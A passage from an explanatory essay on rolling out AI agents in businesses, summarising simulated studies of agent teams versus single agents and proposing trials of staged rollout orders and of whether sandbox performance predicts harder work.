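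The results varied greatly between tasks. In a second task, agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the largest gap between team and single agent on sepsis, but the smallest on the news task, at 3 points. This is direct evidence that a team's good result in one job may not carry over to another.

The experiment suggests that a company should make one party responsible for the whole process from invoice to payment, with the power to stop it, instead of adding another reviewer to each step. That is an extrapolation from simulated work in which the lead was an agent. The goals also conflicted by design, so the teams that caught fewer sepsis cases generally saved more money. The study used only Claude models and didn't test caps, rankings or stages.

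*Worse Together* (2026) found that in four simulated environments where agents served several people at once, giving each person a separate agent often worked less well than using one coordinator, partly because requests failed to reach or influence the other agents. A team lead or extra guidance could help, but a shared workspace may have neither. If sales and finance each use their own agent on the same customer records, a successful trial of each agent alone wouldn't test how the agents interact.

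### The missing trial

None of these experiments compares rollout orders. A direct test would randomly assign similar business units to one of three plans. The first would give the agent access to actions in order of severity and reversibility, the second in order of expected savings, and the third all at once. All three would use the same agent and permanent controls. Researchers would measure unrecovered losses, time to detect errors, work completed and hours of human review.

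Serious incidents are probably too rare for a trial of ordinary size to show whether staging reduces them. If 2% of units had one in a year under immediate rollout and staging halved that, researchers would need about 2,300 units in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A more practical trial would use copies of business systems with planted errors, attacks and failed backups, so researchers could count severe outcomes without anyone losing money. It would not show how well the copies represent a real company.

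Another trial would test whether performance on contained work carries over to harder work. Researchers could take 50 combinations of model, instructions and tools and measure each on contained work, then on harder work in a sandbox. If the first score predicted the second, companies could give a clean record more weight. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes related experiments as future work, in which evidence from a sandbox or from simulated trading would earn an agent more authority below a fixed ceiling.
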